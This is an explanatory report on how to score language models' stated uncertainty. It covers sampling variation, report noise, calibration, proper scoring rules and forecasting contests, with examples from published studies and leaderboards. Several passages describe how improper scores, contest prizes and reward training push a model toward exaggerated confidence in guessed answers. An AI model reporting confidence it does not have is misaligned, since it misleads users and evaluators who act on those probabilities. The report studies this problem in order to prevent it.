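# Rewarding honest uncertainty in AI models without treating it as unreliability

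## What can vary when a model is uncertain

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It may give two different answers to the same question, sometimes because it never learned the fact and sometimes because part of the process is erratic. Developers score these answers to compare and train models, and a score that penalizes every kind of variation can train a model not to express uncertainty. Statisticians and weather forecasters faced a similar problem decades earlier when grading probabilistic forecasts, and much of their work applies to language models.

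In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, then one of the best open-weight models, for the birthday of the first author, Adam Tauman Kalai. The prompt included the instruction "If you know, just respond with DD-MM." The model gave a different date in each of three attempts: 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01. All three were wrong, since Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

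If the model had answered 03-07 all three times, it would have been just as wrong, and a reader would have had less reason to doubt it. Only the disagreement between the dates showed that it didn't know, because each answer was a bare date with no warning. Most people ask only once, though, so they wouldn't see the disagreement. The model could have declined to answer, as the prompt invited it to. But OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that a test that counts only right answers gives a guessed date a 1-in-365 chance of a point and "I don't know" no chance.

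### How a model produces an answer

A model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the program randomly draws one according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. If the model has not learned a person's birthday, it may spread its probability over many dates, so its answer to the same question can change from one run to the next, which is called sampling variation.

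A setting called temperature controls how closely the draw of each token follows the model's computed probabilities. Temperature 1 uses the probabilities unchanged, lower settings favour the likelier tokens, and higher settings flatten the differences. If a model gives the next token a 70% chance of being A and a 30% chance of being B, the draw produces A about 84% of the time at temperature 0.5, about 60% at temperature 2, and always at temperature 0. What the model has learned is the same at every setting, so an evaluator who does not know the temperature can learn little from ten identical answers. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026) reports default temperatures of 0.8 for the DeepSeek and GLM models and 1 for Google's Gemini. Some of that study's runs at higher temperatures failed because the models no longer produced valid JSON, the data format that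 the task required, and such failures are not evidence of what a model knows.

Training also affects the variation. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection. Developers then often use reinforcement learning, in which the model samples several responses to a prompt, a scorer gives each response a number called the reward, and an update makes the better-scoring responses more likely. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) had a model produce eight forecasts for each question about a news event, and rewarded each forecast relative to the average of the eight. Their reward was a fixed formula that compared the forecast with what happened. Many tasks have no such formula, so developers use a reward model, which is a second model trained on human or AI preferences between answers to estimate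 how good a new answer is. With either kind of reward, if confident wording gets a higher reward, training will make the wording more confident, whether or not the model has learned anything new.

### One question, ten runs

Evaluators use the word "variance" for several different things. We can distinguish them by imagining three models that are each asked the same question ten times, with two possible answers, A and B.

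| What the ten runs contain | Name of the variation | What someone who asks once receives |
|---|---|---|
| "70% A" in every run | Uncertainty stated in one answer | The full extent of the doubt |
| A in seven runs, B in three, no probabilities | Sampling variation | "A" or "B", with no warning |
| A probability for A that wanders between 50% and 90% | Report noise | A figure that may be 20 points off the average |

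Suppose the wandering probabilities are 55, 90, 60, 80, 70, 50, 85, 75, 65 and 70%. Each of the three models then averages 70% for A over ten runs. An evaluator who looks only at averages could not tell them apart, but a user who acts on any probability above 80% could. That user would never act on the steady 70%, but would act on two of the ten wandering reports without any new evidence.

In this report, spread means any variation in what a model puts forward, whether across the outcomes it gives probability to or across repeated runs. Stated confidence is the probability or interval the model reports for its answer. Report noise is the difference between probabilities the model states for the same question on the same evidence. Outputs often mix these kinds of variation. If a model gives "A, 70%" in one run and "B, 60%" in the next, the answer has changed and the probability of A has fallen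 from 70% to 40%. An evaluator who compared only 70% and 60% would miss most of that change.

### Calibration, sharpness and overconfidence

One run cannot show whether 70% was the right figure. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Kalai and colleagues use an example from the statistician A. P. Dawid, who wrote about weather forecasters in 1982. If a forecaster is calibrated, it should rain on about 70% of all the days with a 70% forecast of rain. Calibration is therefore a property of a collection of forecasts, so a single dry day after a 70% forecast cannot show whether the forecaster is calibrated.

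Sharpness is how concentrated the forecasts are, regardless of the outcomes. A forecaster who gives the yearly frequency of rain every morning can be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Forecasts close to 0% or 100% are sharp, and they are useful if they are also calibrated. When they are more extreme than the observed frequencies justify, the forecaster is overconfident. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) uses the example of an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time. Repeating the question would not reveal this 20-point overconfidence, because the AI could report 90% in every run, with no report noise.

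### What sampling variation can reveal

There is good evidence that disagreement between a model's runs can accurately reflect its uncertainty. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled many answers to each question at temperature 1, grouped those with the same meaning ("Paris" and "It's Paris"), and took the largest group's share of the samples as the model's confidence. In base models, which have only been pretrained, this confidence matched accuracy well, even though nobody had trained them for it. When about 70% of the samples agreed, the most common answer was right about 70% of the time.

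Their explanation is that pretraining penalises a mismatch between probability and accuracy. If a model put 70% of its probability on answers that were right only 60% of the time, it could predict text better by moving some of that probability elsewhere, and training should produce such an easy improvement. The model can make this correction only if it can estimate at the outset how likely it is to reach a given answer. It often cannot do this when it reasons step by step before answering, and its probabilities no longer matched its accuracy in that condition. They also stopped matching after instruction-tuning with reinforcement learning.

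This breakdown does not occur in every model. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions. When models answered the same question 100 times, the answers they gave more often were more likely to be correct, and this held for every model tested. In o1-preview, which OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length, an answer's frequency and accuracy were roughly equal. The paper also measured the confidence that models stated as a percentage, and found much more room for improvement there.

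In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) had four leading models answer each SimpleQA question twice, judge whether the two responses were consistent, and decline to answer if they were not. Wrong answers became rarer, but so did right ones, because a model can give inconsistent responses to a question that it would otherwise have got right.

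A model can also repeat the same wrong answer when asked again. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, collected three additional answers to each of 99 trivia questions. DeepSeek Flash made nine errors, and in four of them all three additional answers repeated the mistake. The same happened with two of Claude Sonnet 5's eight errors. These numbers are tiny, but they are enough to show that a consistent answer isn't always one the model knows.

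A model's wording is a poor guide to how much its answers vary, and it leaves out much of the uncertainty that repeated sampling reveals. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes a measure that compares how decisive an answer sounds with how often repeated samples contradict it. Leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7, which the paper interprets as weak alignment.

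### How large report noise is

Meyer and colleagues also measured report noise directly. They kept each question and its answer fixed and asked for the confidence again in equivalent words, once as the chance of being right and once as the chance of being wrong. The stated probability moved by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, depending on the model and the wording. For between 4% and 9% of the answers, the change in wording alone moved the stated probability across a threshold of 0.8.

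*The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) ran a forecasting system built on a small, 7-billion-parameter model twice on the same questions with different random seeds. The system's probabilities moved by 0.06 on average and 12% of its forecasts flipped, even though each forecast was the median of five samples. Some of this variation may come from the search step, since the system writes its own queries and could have read different articles the second time.

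*CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) found much steadier behaviour. A model made three forecasts for each of 6,075 responses to a business survey. About 96% of the variance in the forecasts was between survey responses, and about 4% was between repeated calls for the same response. These shares depend, however, on how much the survey responses differ. The 4% corresponds to a standard deviation one fifth as large as that of all the forecasts together, which is harmless for studying averages but could matter to someone acting on a single forecast.

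Varying the wording of a question can show whether a model's error is noise or a repeated mistake. *Latent Coherence* (2026) uses three wordings to test whether models' probabilities fit together. Suppose that rain is 50% likely, and that a match has a 60% chance of cancellation if it rains and 10% if it stays dry. The overall chance of cancellation must then be 35%, so a model that gives 45% when asked directly is 10 points too high. If the gap scatters around zero across wordings, the model's reports are noisy, and averaging them will help. If the gap persists under every wording, the judgments themselves are inconsistent, and averaging won't remove it.

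Research on human forecasters makes a similar distinction. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, divide forecasting error into bias (systematic error in one direction), a lack of relevant information, and noise (variation unrelated to the outcome). Their noise is broader than report noise because it includes irrelevant differences between questions. Using data from four years of forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community, they attribute a surprisingly large part of the improvement in forecasting to reduced noise. Turtel and colleagues apply the same division to language models and add that a noisy forecaster with little bias may suit a user who can average many forecasts, while a user who acts on each one will want less noise.

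### Ignorance and chance

Uncertainty also differs in its source. More knowledge would remove what researchers call epistemic uncertainty, but no amount would remove aleatoric uncertainty. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) illustrates aleatoric uncertainty with a fair coin, for which no further data will support a better forecast than 50% heads. Kalai's birthday is a clear case of epistemic uncertainty, because a model with access to the right record could look up the date.

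Some uncertainty can be removed by a better procedure, without any new facts. Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. In ten trials it answered "2" or "3". The correct answer is 1, which can be worked out from the question alone. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons before it answers, spelled out the word and counted correctly. Someone who saw only DeepSeek-V3's answers would see the same kind of variation as in the birthdays, which came from a missing fact.

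A score that forgave unavoidable uncertainty and penalised the rest would have to tell the two apart, and Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, give reasons to doubt that anyone can do so reliably. An ambiguous question produces uncertainty that no knowledge of the world will remove, but a model that can ask the user what they meant may remove it with one reply. Researchers also disagree on the definitions. Suppose a learner has ruled out every possibility except that an event is certain or that it is impossible. Its removable uncertainty is at a maximum if defined by disagreement between the remaining possibilities, but close to zero if defined by how many remain. Kirchhof and colleagues also cite experiments in which estimates of removable and unavoidable uncertainty had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so the estimates were measuring nearly the same thing. *Uncertainty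 Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2025) classes variability between samples as a mixture of both, so repeated runs do not separate them either.

### The question for a score

A score that deducts points whenever ten runs disagree would penalise both the model that answered A seven times and B three times and the model whose reported probability varied. It would not penalise a model that answered "70% A" every time, or one that answered "100% A" every time, even if A was right on only 70% of such questions. Training on that score could reduce report noise, or it could produce more models that are consistently overconfident. Anyone who builds or judges a score therefore needs to know which kinds of spread it should penalise, ignore or reward.

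## Choosing a score that makes the honest probability the best report

An evaluator can avoid penalising honest doubt by using a proper scoring rule, which gives a forecaster its best expected score when it reports the probability it believes. The evaluator needs only the reported probability and the outcome, so nobody has to look inside a model to check whether its doubt is genuine.

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p and reports q. Let x = 1 if the event happens and x = 0 if it does not, and let S(q, x) be the loss that the rule assigns. The forecaster's expected loss is then

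p × S(q, 1) + (1 − p) × S(q, 0).

The rule is proper if, for every p, no report has a lower expected loss than q = p. It is strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected loss. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the same definition for forecasts of any kind, but with scores as rewards to maximise. For a language model, the "belief" is the probability that its training and the prompt support, so the definition applies whether or not the model believes things as a person does.

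### Squared error and absolute error

The Brier score is the squared difference between the report and the outcome, so the loss is (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it does not. The expected loss is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The report q does not affect p(1 − p), and (q − p)² is zero only when q = p, so the Brier score is strictly proper.

The term p(1 − p) is the penalty due to the uncertainty itself. It is 0.21 when p is 0.7 and almost 0.01 when p is 0.99, so an honest model will have a worse average score on hard questions than on easy ones. Gneiting and Raftery therefore warn that scores are directly comparable only when the forecasters faced the same questions.

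The term (q − p)² is the extra expected loss from reporting the wrong probability, including errors caused by noise in the reports. The model in the previous section gave ten reports that varied between 50% and 90% and averaged 70%. If 70% was the right probability, its expected loss is 0.225 instead of 0.21, because the squared deviations of its reports average 0.015.

Absolute error looks like an equally sensible choice, but it rewards exaggeration. With a belief of 0.7, the expected loss is

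0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q = 0.7 − 0.4q,

which keeps falling until q reaches 1. The honest report has an expected loss of 0.42, and a claim of certainty has 0.30. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, give the general formula, p + q(1 − 2p). The best report is 1 whenever p is above one half and 0 whenever it is below, so a model trained on absolute error would learn to claim certainty about anything it thought more likely than not.

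The same fault appears if the reward is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Metaculus, a website that runs forecasting tournaments, illustrates this in its *Scores FAQ* with the chance of rolling a six. A forecaster who honestly reports 17% expects a reward of 0.72, while one who reports 5% expects 0.80.

Accuracy measures how often the answer rated most likely is right. Gneiting and Raftery class it as proper but not strictly proper. Exaggerating 51% to 99% neither raises nor lowers the score, because both reports name the same answer.

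### The log and spherical scores

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster who believes the probability of an event is p but reports q expects a score of p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q). The slope of this expression with respect to q is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = p, where the expected score is highest. Reporting anything else lowers the expected score by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

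The spherical score takes the probability given to what happened and divides it by r = √(q² + (1 − q)²). We can see why it is proper by drawing the belief as an arrow from the origin to (p, 1 − p) and the report as an arrow from the origin to (q, 1 − q). The expected score is the length of the belief arrow multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the arrows, so it is highest when they point the same way, which happens only when q = p.

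There are infinitely many other proper scores, and one construction produces them all. Draw a curve G(q) between 0 and 1 that bends upwards throughout, which mathematicians call strictly convex. When the forecaster reports q, draw the straight line that touches the curve at q. The line's height at 1 is the score if the event happens, and its height at 0 is the score if it does not:

S(q, 1) = G(q) + (1 − q)G′(q) and S(q, 0) = G(q) − qG′(q).

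A forecaster who believes the probability is p expects a score equal to the line's height at p. Since the line lies below the curve except where they touch, this expected score is highest when the line touches the curve at p, which happens when the forecaster reports p. If G(q) is q² − q, the two formulas give −(1 − q)² and −q², which is the Brier score with its sign reversed. The curve q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q) gives the log score, and r gives the spherical score. Gneiting and Raftery also prove the converse, that every proper score comes from a convex curve in this way, apart from some technical exceptions.

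### How the rules treat confident errors

The table shows each rule's loss if the event happens, followed by its loss if it does not. Log loss is the log score with its sign reversed, and spherical loss is 1 minus the spherical score.

| Report | Absolute error | Brier score | Log loss | Spherical loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.69 / 0.69 | 0.29 / 0.29 |
| 0.7 | 0.30 / 0.70 | 0.09 / 0.49 | 0.36 / 1.20 | 0.08 / 0.61 |
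| 0.9 | 0.10 / 0.90 | 0.01 / 0.81 | 0.11 / 2.30 | 0.01 / 0.89 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 / 0.99 | 0.0001 / 0.98 | 0.01 / 4.61 | 0.00005 / 0.99 |

A mistaken report of 0.99 has twice the log loss of a mistaken 0.9. Its Brier and spherical losses are only slightly higher than those of a mistaken 0.9, because neither loss can exceed 1. If the event's true chance is 70%, the average losses are as follows.

| Report | Absolute error | Brier score | Log loss | Spherical loss |
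|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.693 | 0.293 |
| 0.7 | 0.420 | 0.210 | 0.611 | 0.238 |
| 0.9 | 0.340 | 0.250 | 0.765 | 0.271 |
| 0.99 | 0.304 | 0.294 | 1.389 | 0.297 |

The honest report of 0.7 has the lowest loss under all three proper rules, but the rules rank the mistaken reports differently. The reports of 0.5 and 0.9 are both 20 points off and have the same Brier score, but log loss is lower for the cautious report and spherical loss is lower for the overconfident one. Two leaderboards could therefore use strictly proper rules and still rank the same imperfect models differently. Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026) found in *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* that the choice of rule also affects what a model learns from limited data.

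MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, explains how to compare the rules' sensitivity to small errors. The expected loss from a slightly wrong report is about half the squared error multiplied by the second derivative of the curve G. For the Brier score, that derivative is 2 at every probability. For the log score, it is 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 4 at 50% and 101 at 99%, so the expected loss from the same small error is about 25 times as large near 99% as near 50%. The spherical score is most sensitive in the middle, which MacKay suggests may suit finely balanced questions, such as telling a slightly biased coin from a fair one.

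These sensitivities matter because people act on forecasts at different thresholds. One user may take a precaution when the risk passes 5%, and another only when it passes 60%. Gneiting and Raftery describe a result by the statistician Mark Schervish that a proper score is a weighted total over all such thresholds. The Brier score weights them equally, while the log score gives far more weight to those near 0 and 1. If users need to tell a 1% risk of a dangerous error from a 0.1% risk, the log score suits them better.

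Another reason MacKay favours the log score is that it depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. No other kind of proper score has this property when there are more than two possible outcomes. The Brier score, for example, also depends on how the forecaster divided the remaining probability. Suppose one forecaster gives Brazil a 50% chance of winning a football match, 30% of drawing and 20% of losing, while another gives 55%, 45% and 0%. If Brazil wins, the first forecaster gets the better Brier score despite having given the win a lower probability. The same issue arises in a multiple-choice benchmark with four options.

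The log score has no upper limit on its loss, so one report of 0% for something that happens makes a model's average infinitely bad. A single error in the answer key could have the same effect. Metaculus therefore limits reports on yes-or-no questions to between 0.1% and 99.9%. According to its FAQ, moving from 99% to 99.9% improves the log score by only 0.009 if the forecaster is right and worsens it by 2.3 if not. The Brier score is a reasonable default for yes-or-no questions because it avoids infinite losses and is easy to split into parts that measure calibration and resolution. However, it barely separates 99% from 99.9%.

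All three rules treat "yes" and "no" symmetrically, which may be unsuitable for rare disasters. MacKay describes an alternative for an earthquake forecaster, who reports a probability q and receives 1 − q in every period, plus ln q if an earthquake occurs. Raising the forecast from one in a million to one in ten lowers the usual payment by a tenth, but reduces the deduction if an earthquake occurs from 13.8 to 2.3. This score is also proper, and it could suit a monitor that estimates the chance of a rare but serious failure.

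### From weather forecasts to a general theory

Proper scores began with Brier's (1950) complaint, in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, that forecasters often found it easier to analyse how a forecast would affect their score than to analyse the weather. They might then forecast something other than what they expected, which Brier called "hedging" or "playing the system."

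Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, demonstrated the new score on ten actual rain forecasts. He added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his scale runs from 0 to 2 and his figures are twice those used here. On that scale, the ten forecasts scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and a forecaster who had said 30% every time would have scored 0.42. Forecasters who gave only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them would soon find that this worsened their scores. Bureau staff tried the score for several months on six-hour forecasts, and Brier attributed some of the early criticism to their disillusionment at how seldom they could predict rain with confidence.

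Gneiting and Raftery trace the idea of a proper score to the statistician I. J. Good, who proposed the log score in 1952. The meteorologists Allan Murphy and Edward Epstein published a note on probability forecasts and hedging in 1967, and the word "proper" apparently dates from a 1968 paper by Robert Winkler and Murphy. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) outlines the mathematical history. John McCarthy characterised the proper scores for a finite set of outcomes in 1956, and Leonard Savage used them in 1971 as a foundation for the theory of probability as personal belief. Gneiting and Raftery extended the characterisation to almost any kind of forecast in a 2007 paper in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*.

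### When only first place counts

All of these results assume that the forecaster wants the best expected score. If the reward isn't proportional to the score, the forecaster can again gain by exaggerating. MacKay notes that a weather forecaster's bonus must rise in proportion to the score and must not depend on passing a threshold. Suppose the bonus requires a Brier loss below 0.05 on a question. A forecaster who honestly reports 70% can never earn it, because the loss is 0.09 even when the event happens. Reporting 90% would earn the bonus whenever the event happens, which the forecaster believes is 70% likely.

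A contest with a single winner has the same problem. Suppose 100 entrants all believe that an event is 70% likely and all report 0.7. They tie, and if the organiser breaks ties at random, each has a 1% chance of winning. An entrant who reports 1 instead wins outright whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time, even though their expected Brier loss rises from 0.21 to 0.30.

Adding questions doesn't help in this idealised case. If the other 99 entrants submit identical honest forecasts on 500 questions, an entrant who exaggerates on one question still wins 70% of the time. That entrant's expected average loss rises by only 0.00018.

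Exaggeration can also improve a forecaster's chance of winning when contestants disagree. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which one forecaster believes an event is 80% likely and the other believes it is 90% likely. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks is 20% likely. By reporting more than 90%, she would win if the event happens, raising her estimated chance of winning to 80%.

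*Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) models forecasters who care about both a proper score and beating a rival. These forecasters typically report probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than they believe. A well-calibrated forecaster can therefore look overconfident. Anyone who takes the reports at face value will be overconfident too, but a reader who knows about the incentive can correct for it.

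Real contestants have acted on it. Witkowski and colleagues cite Andrew Landgraf, who won the 2017 contest to predict US college basketball results on Kaggle, a data science competition platform. Landgraf modelled both the games and the forecasts rivals were likely to submit, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

A forecaster who is ahead has the opposite temptation. MacKay was leading a World Cup prediction tournament in the mathematics department at York with a few games to go, and switched to more cautious probabilities to protect his lead. His new probabilities turned out to be almost exactly the bookmakers', which the head of department, in second place, had been submitting all along.

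Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) prove in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that this kind of hedging can persist however many questions there are. In their model, one forecaster knows the exact chance of every event, while the rest know nothing and report 50%. If the favoured outcome of each event is 90% likely, the expert is more likely to win by reporting 70%. The expert then beats the others if more than 60% of the favoured outcomes occur, whereas reporting 90% would require more than 70%. The gain is tiny, though, because with 32 events an honest expert would lose only about 8 times in 10,000. Monroe and colleagues also find that two contestants will be roughly truthful if both have a real chance of winning and neither is sure what the other will report.

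### Repairs for contests

The simplest fix is to pay every forecaster in proportion to a proper score, but organisers like the publicity of a single large prize. In *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, Kilgour and Gerchak (2004) propose paying each forecaster according to the difference between its score and the average of the others. A forecaster cannot change the others' scores, so reporting its honest probability still maximises its expected payment. Lichtendahl and Winkler propose a joint score, based on business sharing, that encourages forecasters to cooperate. Collecting every forecast before the first outcome, as MacKay recommends, stops people from reacting to the standings but still lets them exaggerate from the start.

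Witkowski and colleagues prove that if a contest must have one winner, it cannot make honesty strictly best in every situation without a random element. They propose a lottery in which everyone starts with an equal chance, which then rises or falls with the difference between the forecaster's proper score and the others' average score. In the contest between 80% and 90%, with the Brier score, the first forecaster expects to win 50.5% of the time if she is honest and 48.5% if she reports certainty. This rewards honesty, but the lottery picks the more accurate forecaster barely more often than a coin toss would. A version with a separate lottery for each question becomes reliable as the number of questions grows.

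*WOMAC* (Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports no known significant competition that has used this lottery or a later alternative that adds random noise when choosing the winner. Both methods can give the prize to someone with a worse score than the top competitor, which would be hard to explain to that competitor.

Srinivasan and colleagues' own proposal, WOMAC, avoids randomness by changing what forecasts are compared with. If an event with a 5% chance happens, a forecaster who said 6% gets a terrible score through bad luck when forecasts are compared with the outcome. WOMAC instead compares each forecast with a combination of the other contestants' forecasts, weighted by how well they matched the outcomes of other questions. On real forecasting data, this predicted contestants' later performance better than the usual ranking did. However, the researchers could not analyse the method's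 incentives directly. A contestant with information that nobody else had could also lose points for using it, which is a concern if the contestants are language models trained on similar text.

### What this means for AI leaderboards

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, ranks AI forecasting systems alongside superforecasters, people who were unusually accurate in earlier tournaments. Its main measure is the Brier Index, which Kučinskas and colleagues define as (1 − √Brier score) × 100%. A system that always forecasts 50% scores 50%, and a perfect forecaster scores 100%. When they introduced the index, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.086 and an index of 70.6%, compared with 0.103 and 67.9% for the best AI systems.

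The institute at first described the index as strictly proper because it never changes the order of two Brier scores. It corrected this in March 2026 after two readers pointed out the mistake. With a single question, the square root turns squared error into absolute error, so the best report for a 70% event is 100%. With two independent 70% questions it is still 100%, and with three it is about 87%. Kučinskas and colleagues found that with ten questions the best report is very close to the true probability. ForecastBench averages over hundreds of questions before taking the square root, so the distortion is small and the ranking is the same as under the Brier score.

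The published ranking still creates the incentives of a contest, but how much they matter depends on the gaps between systems. Suppose two systems make identical forecasts on 500 questions, but one starts 0.001 ahead on the average Brier score. The trailing system could overtake it by reporting 100% on six events to which it assigns a 70% probability, if all six happen. The chance of that is 12%. To close a gap of 0.017, the difference between the superforecasters and the best AI systems above, it would need 95 such events to all happen.

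The gaps between the top forecasters have since become small. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. When scores are this close, luck can decide the ranking, and so could slightly exaggerated probabilities.

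A developer may favor exaggerated forecasts unintentionally if it enters several versions of a system and promotes whichever ranks highest. Exaggeration worsens a version's average score but widens its range of possible scores, so that version may have a better chance of coming first. Limiting the number of entries from each developer would reduce this effect.

A tournament can reduce this problem by changing how it divides the prize money, as Metaculus did. Nuño Sempere and Alex Lawsen, in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021), criticised Metaculus tournaments because prizes for the top few places encouraged people to distort their probabilities. Since March 2024, Metaculus has divided the prize pool in proportion to the square of each forecaster's total score. The score on each question is based on the difference between the forecaster's log score and those of the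 others. Squaring still rewards some risk-taking, because the expected square of a total equals the square of its expected value plus its variance. But for a forecaster who beats the others on average, the squared expected value grows much faster than the variance as the number of independent questions grows. Metaculus therefore calls the method "essentially proper" for large tournaments.

Ranks can also mislead readers. In Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, four professional forecasters finished above every AI system on Metaculus's individual leaderboard. Yet the professionals as a team led the ten best systems by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.935). A leaderboard would be more accurate if it published score differences with their margins of error and gave tied systems the same place. Developers would also gain less from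 exaggerating.

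## Checking calibration before rewarding sharpness

A proper score gives a model its best expected result when it reports its honest probabilities, but an average score doesn't show why a model did badly. The model may know little, or it may know a lot and misstate its confidence, and a developer would fix these faults differently. To separate them, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, proposed maximising sharpness subject to calibration. An evaluator first checks that the stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen, then prefers the most concentrated forecasts among those that pass.

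The order matters because either quality is easy to achieve without the other. A model that claims 100% confidence in every answer is perfectly sharp even if it is guessing, so rewarding sharpness alone would encourage bluffing. If only calibration were rewarded, a model could do well by always quoting the base rate, like the forecaster who gives the yearly frequency of rain every morning. Checking calibration first rules out the model that bluffs. The model that quotes the base rate passes, but it then loses on sharpness to any calibrated model that can partly tell which answers are more likely to be right.

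### Splitting the Brier score

In 1973 Allan Murphy showed that the Brier score already contains both qualities. Suppose a model uses only a few different probabilities. Let w be the share of questions on which it reports q, let f be the frequency with which those events happen, and let b be the frequency over all questions. By the same algebra as for a single event, the average loss on the questions with report q is

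(q − f)² + f(1 − f).

The next step is to average this over all the reports, weighting each by w. The average of f is b, and the average of f² is b² plus the variance of f, so the last term averages to

b(1 − b) − Σ w(f − b)².

Putting the pieces together gives

Brier score = Σ w(q − f)² − Σ w(f − b)² + b(1 − b).

The first term is miscalibration, the squared gap between forecasts and observed frequencies. (Meteorologists call it "reliability", although lower is better.) The second is resolution, which lowers the loss when outcome frequencies differ between cases with different forecasts. The third is outcome uncertainty, which depends only on the questions. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) adds that resolution equals the variance of the forecasts after each one is corrected to its observed frequency. A score should therefore reward this kind of spread.

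A test has 100 statements, half of them true. A model can sort them into two groups of 50, with 40 true statements in the first group and 10 in the second. The table compares four ways the model could report probabilities for the two groups, with the first group's probability listed first.

| Report | Miscalibration | Resolution | Outcome uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for everything | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
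| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The last three rows reflect the same knowledge. Reporting it as certainty adds 0.04 to the loss and makes the reports sharper without improving their resolution, which is still 0.09. Excessive caution adds just as much to the loss here, since 0.6 is as far from 0.8 as 1 is.

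The 1-and-0 model still beats the model that always predicts 0.5 because it sorts likely cases from unlikely ones, but a developer who looked only at Brier scores might credit its overconfidence instead. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends the split to proper scores in general. The penalty for overconfidence depends on the score. Under the log score it would be infinite in this example, because the model assigned zero probability to 20 of the 100 outcomes.

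### Reading a reliability diagram

A reliability diagram displays the first two terms of the split. The evaluator groups forecasts with similar probabilities, then plots each group's average forecast on the horizontal axis and its observed frequency on the vertical axis. The points for a calibrated model lie on the diagonal. In the example, the honest model has points at (0.8, 0.8) and (0.2, 0.2), while the overconfident one has points at (1, 0.8) and (0, 0.2). A line through the overconfident model's points is flatter than the diagonal, and a line through the cautious model's points is steeper. The model that always forecasts 0.5 has a single point in the middle.

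A point's vertical distance from the diagonal shows miscalibration, and its vertical distance from a horizontal line at the base rate shows resolution. The number of forecasts in each group should appear beside its point, because a point based on five answers can lie far from the diagonal by chance.

If the horizontal axis shows a model's confidence in its answers and the vertical axis shows its accuracy, an overconfident model's points fall below the diagonal. The overconfident model in the example would have one point, at 100% confidence and 80% accuracy.

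The diagram also shows which faults an evaluator can correct afterwards. Zhu and Ebert, who work on checking weather forecasts, explain that statistical correction can always improve calibration in principle but cannot improve resolution. Replacing every 1 with 0.8 and every 0 with 0.2 would fix the overconfident model's calibration. Replacing numbers this way would not help the model that always outputs 0.5, because it gives both groups the same number.

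Such a correction tends to look better on the data used to find it than on new questions. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* shows that splitting the score on a finite sample overestimates what correction could achieve. The evaluator should therefore fit the correction on one set of questions and test it on another.

### Checking forecasts of a number

A forecast of a number, such as tomorrow's temperature, assigns probabilities to a whole range of values. To check its calibration, forecasters use the probability integral transform (PIT), which is the probability that the forecast gave to values at or below the one that occurred. If a model gives a 30% chance that a river is no longer than 400 km, and the river is exactly 400 km long, the PIT value is 0.3. Over many calibrated forecasts, a tenth of the PIT values should fall between 0 and 0.1, another tenth between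 0.1 and 0.2, and so on, which makes a flat histogram. (Meteorologists use a similar plot of ranks for ensembles.)

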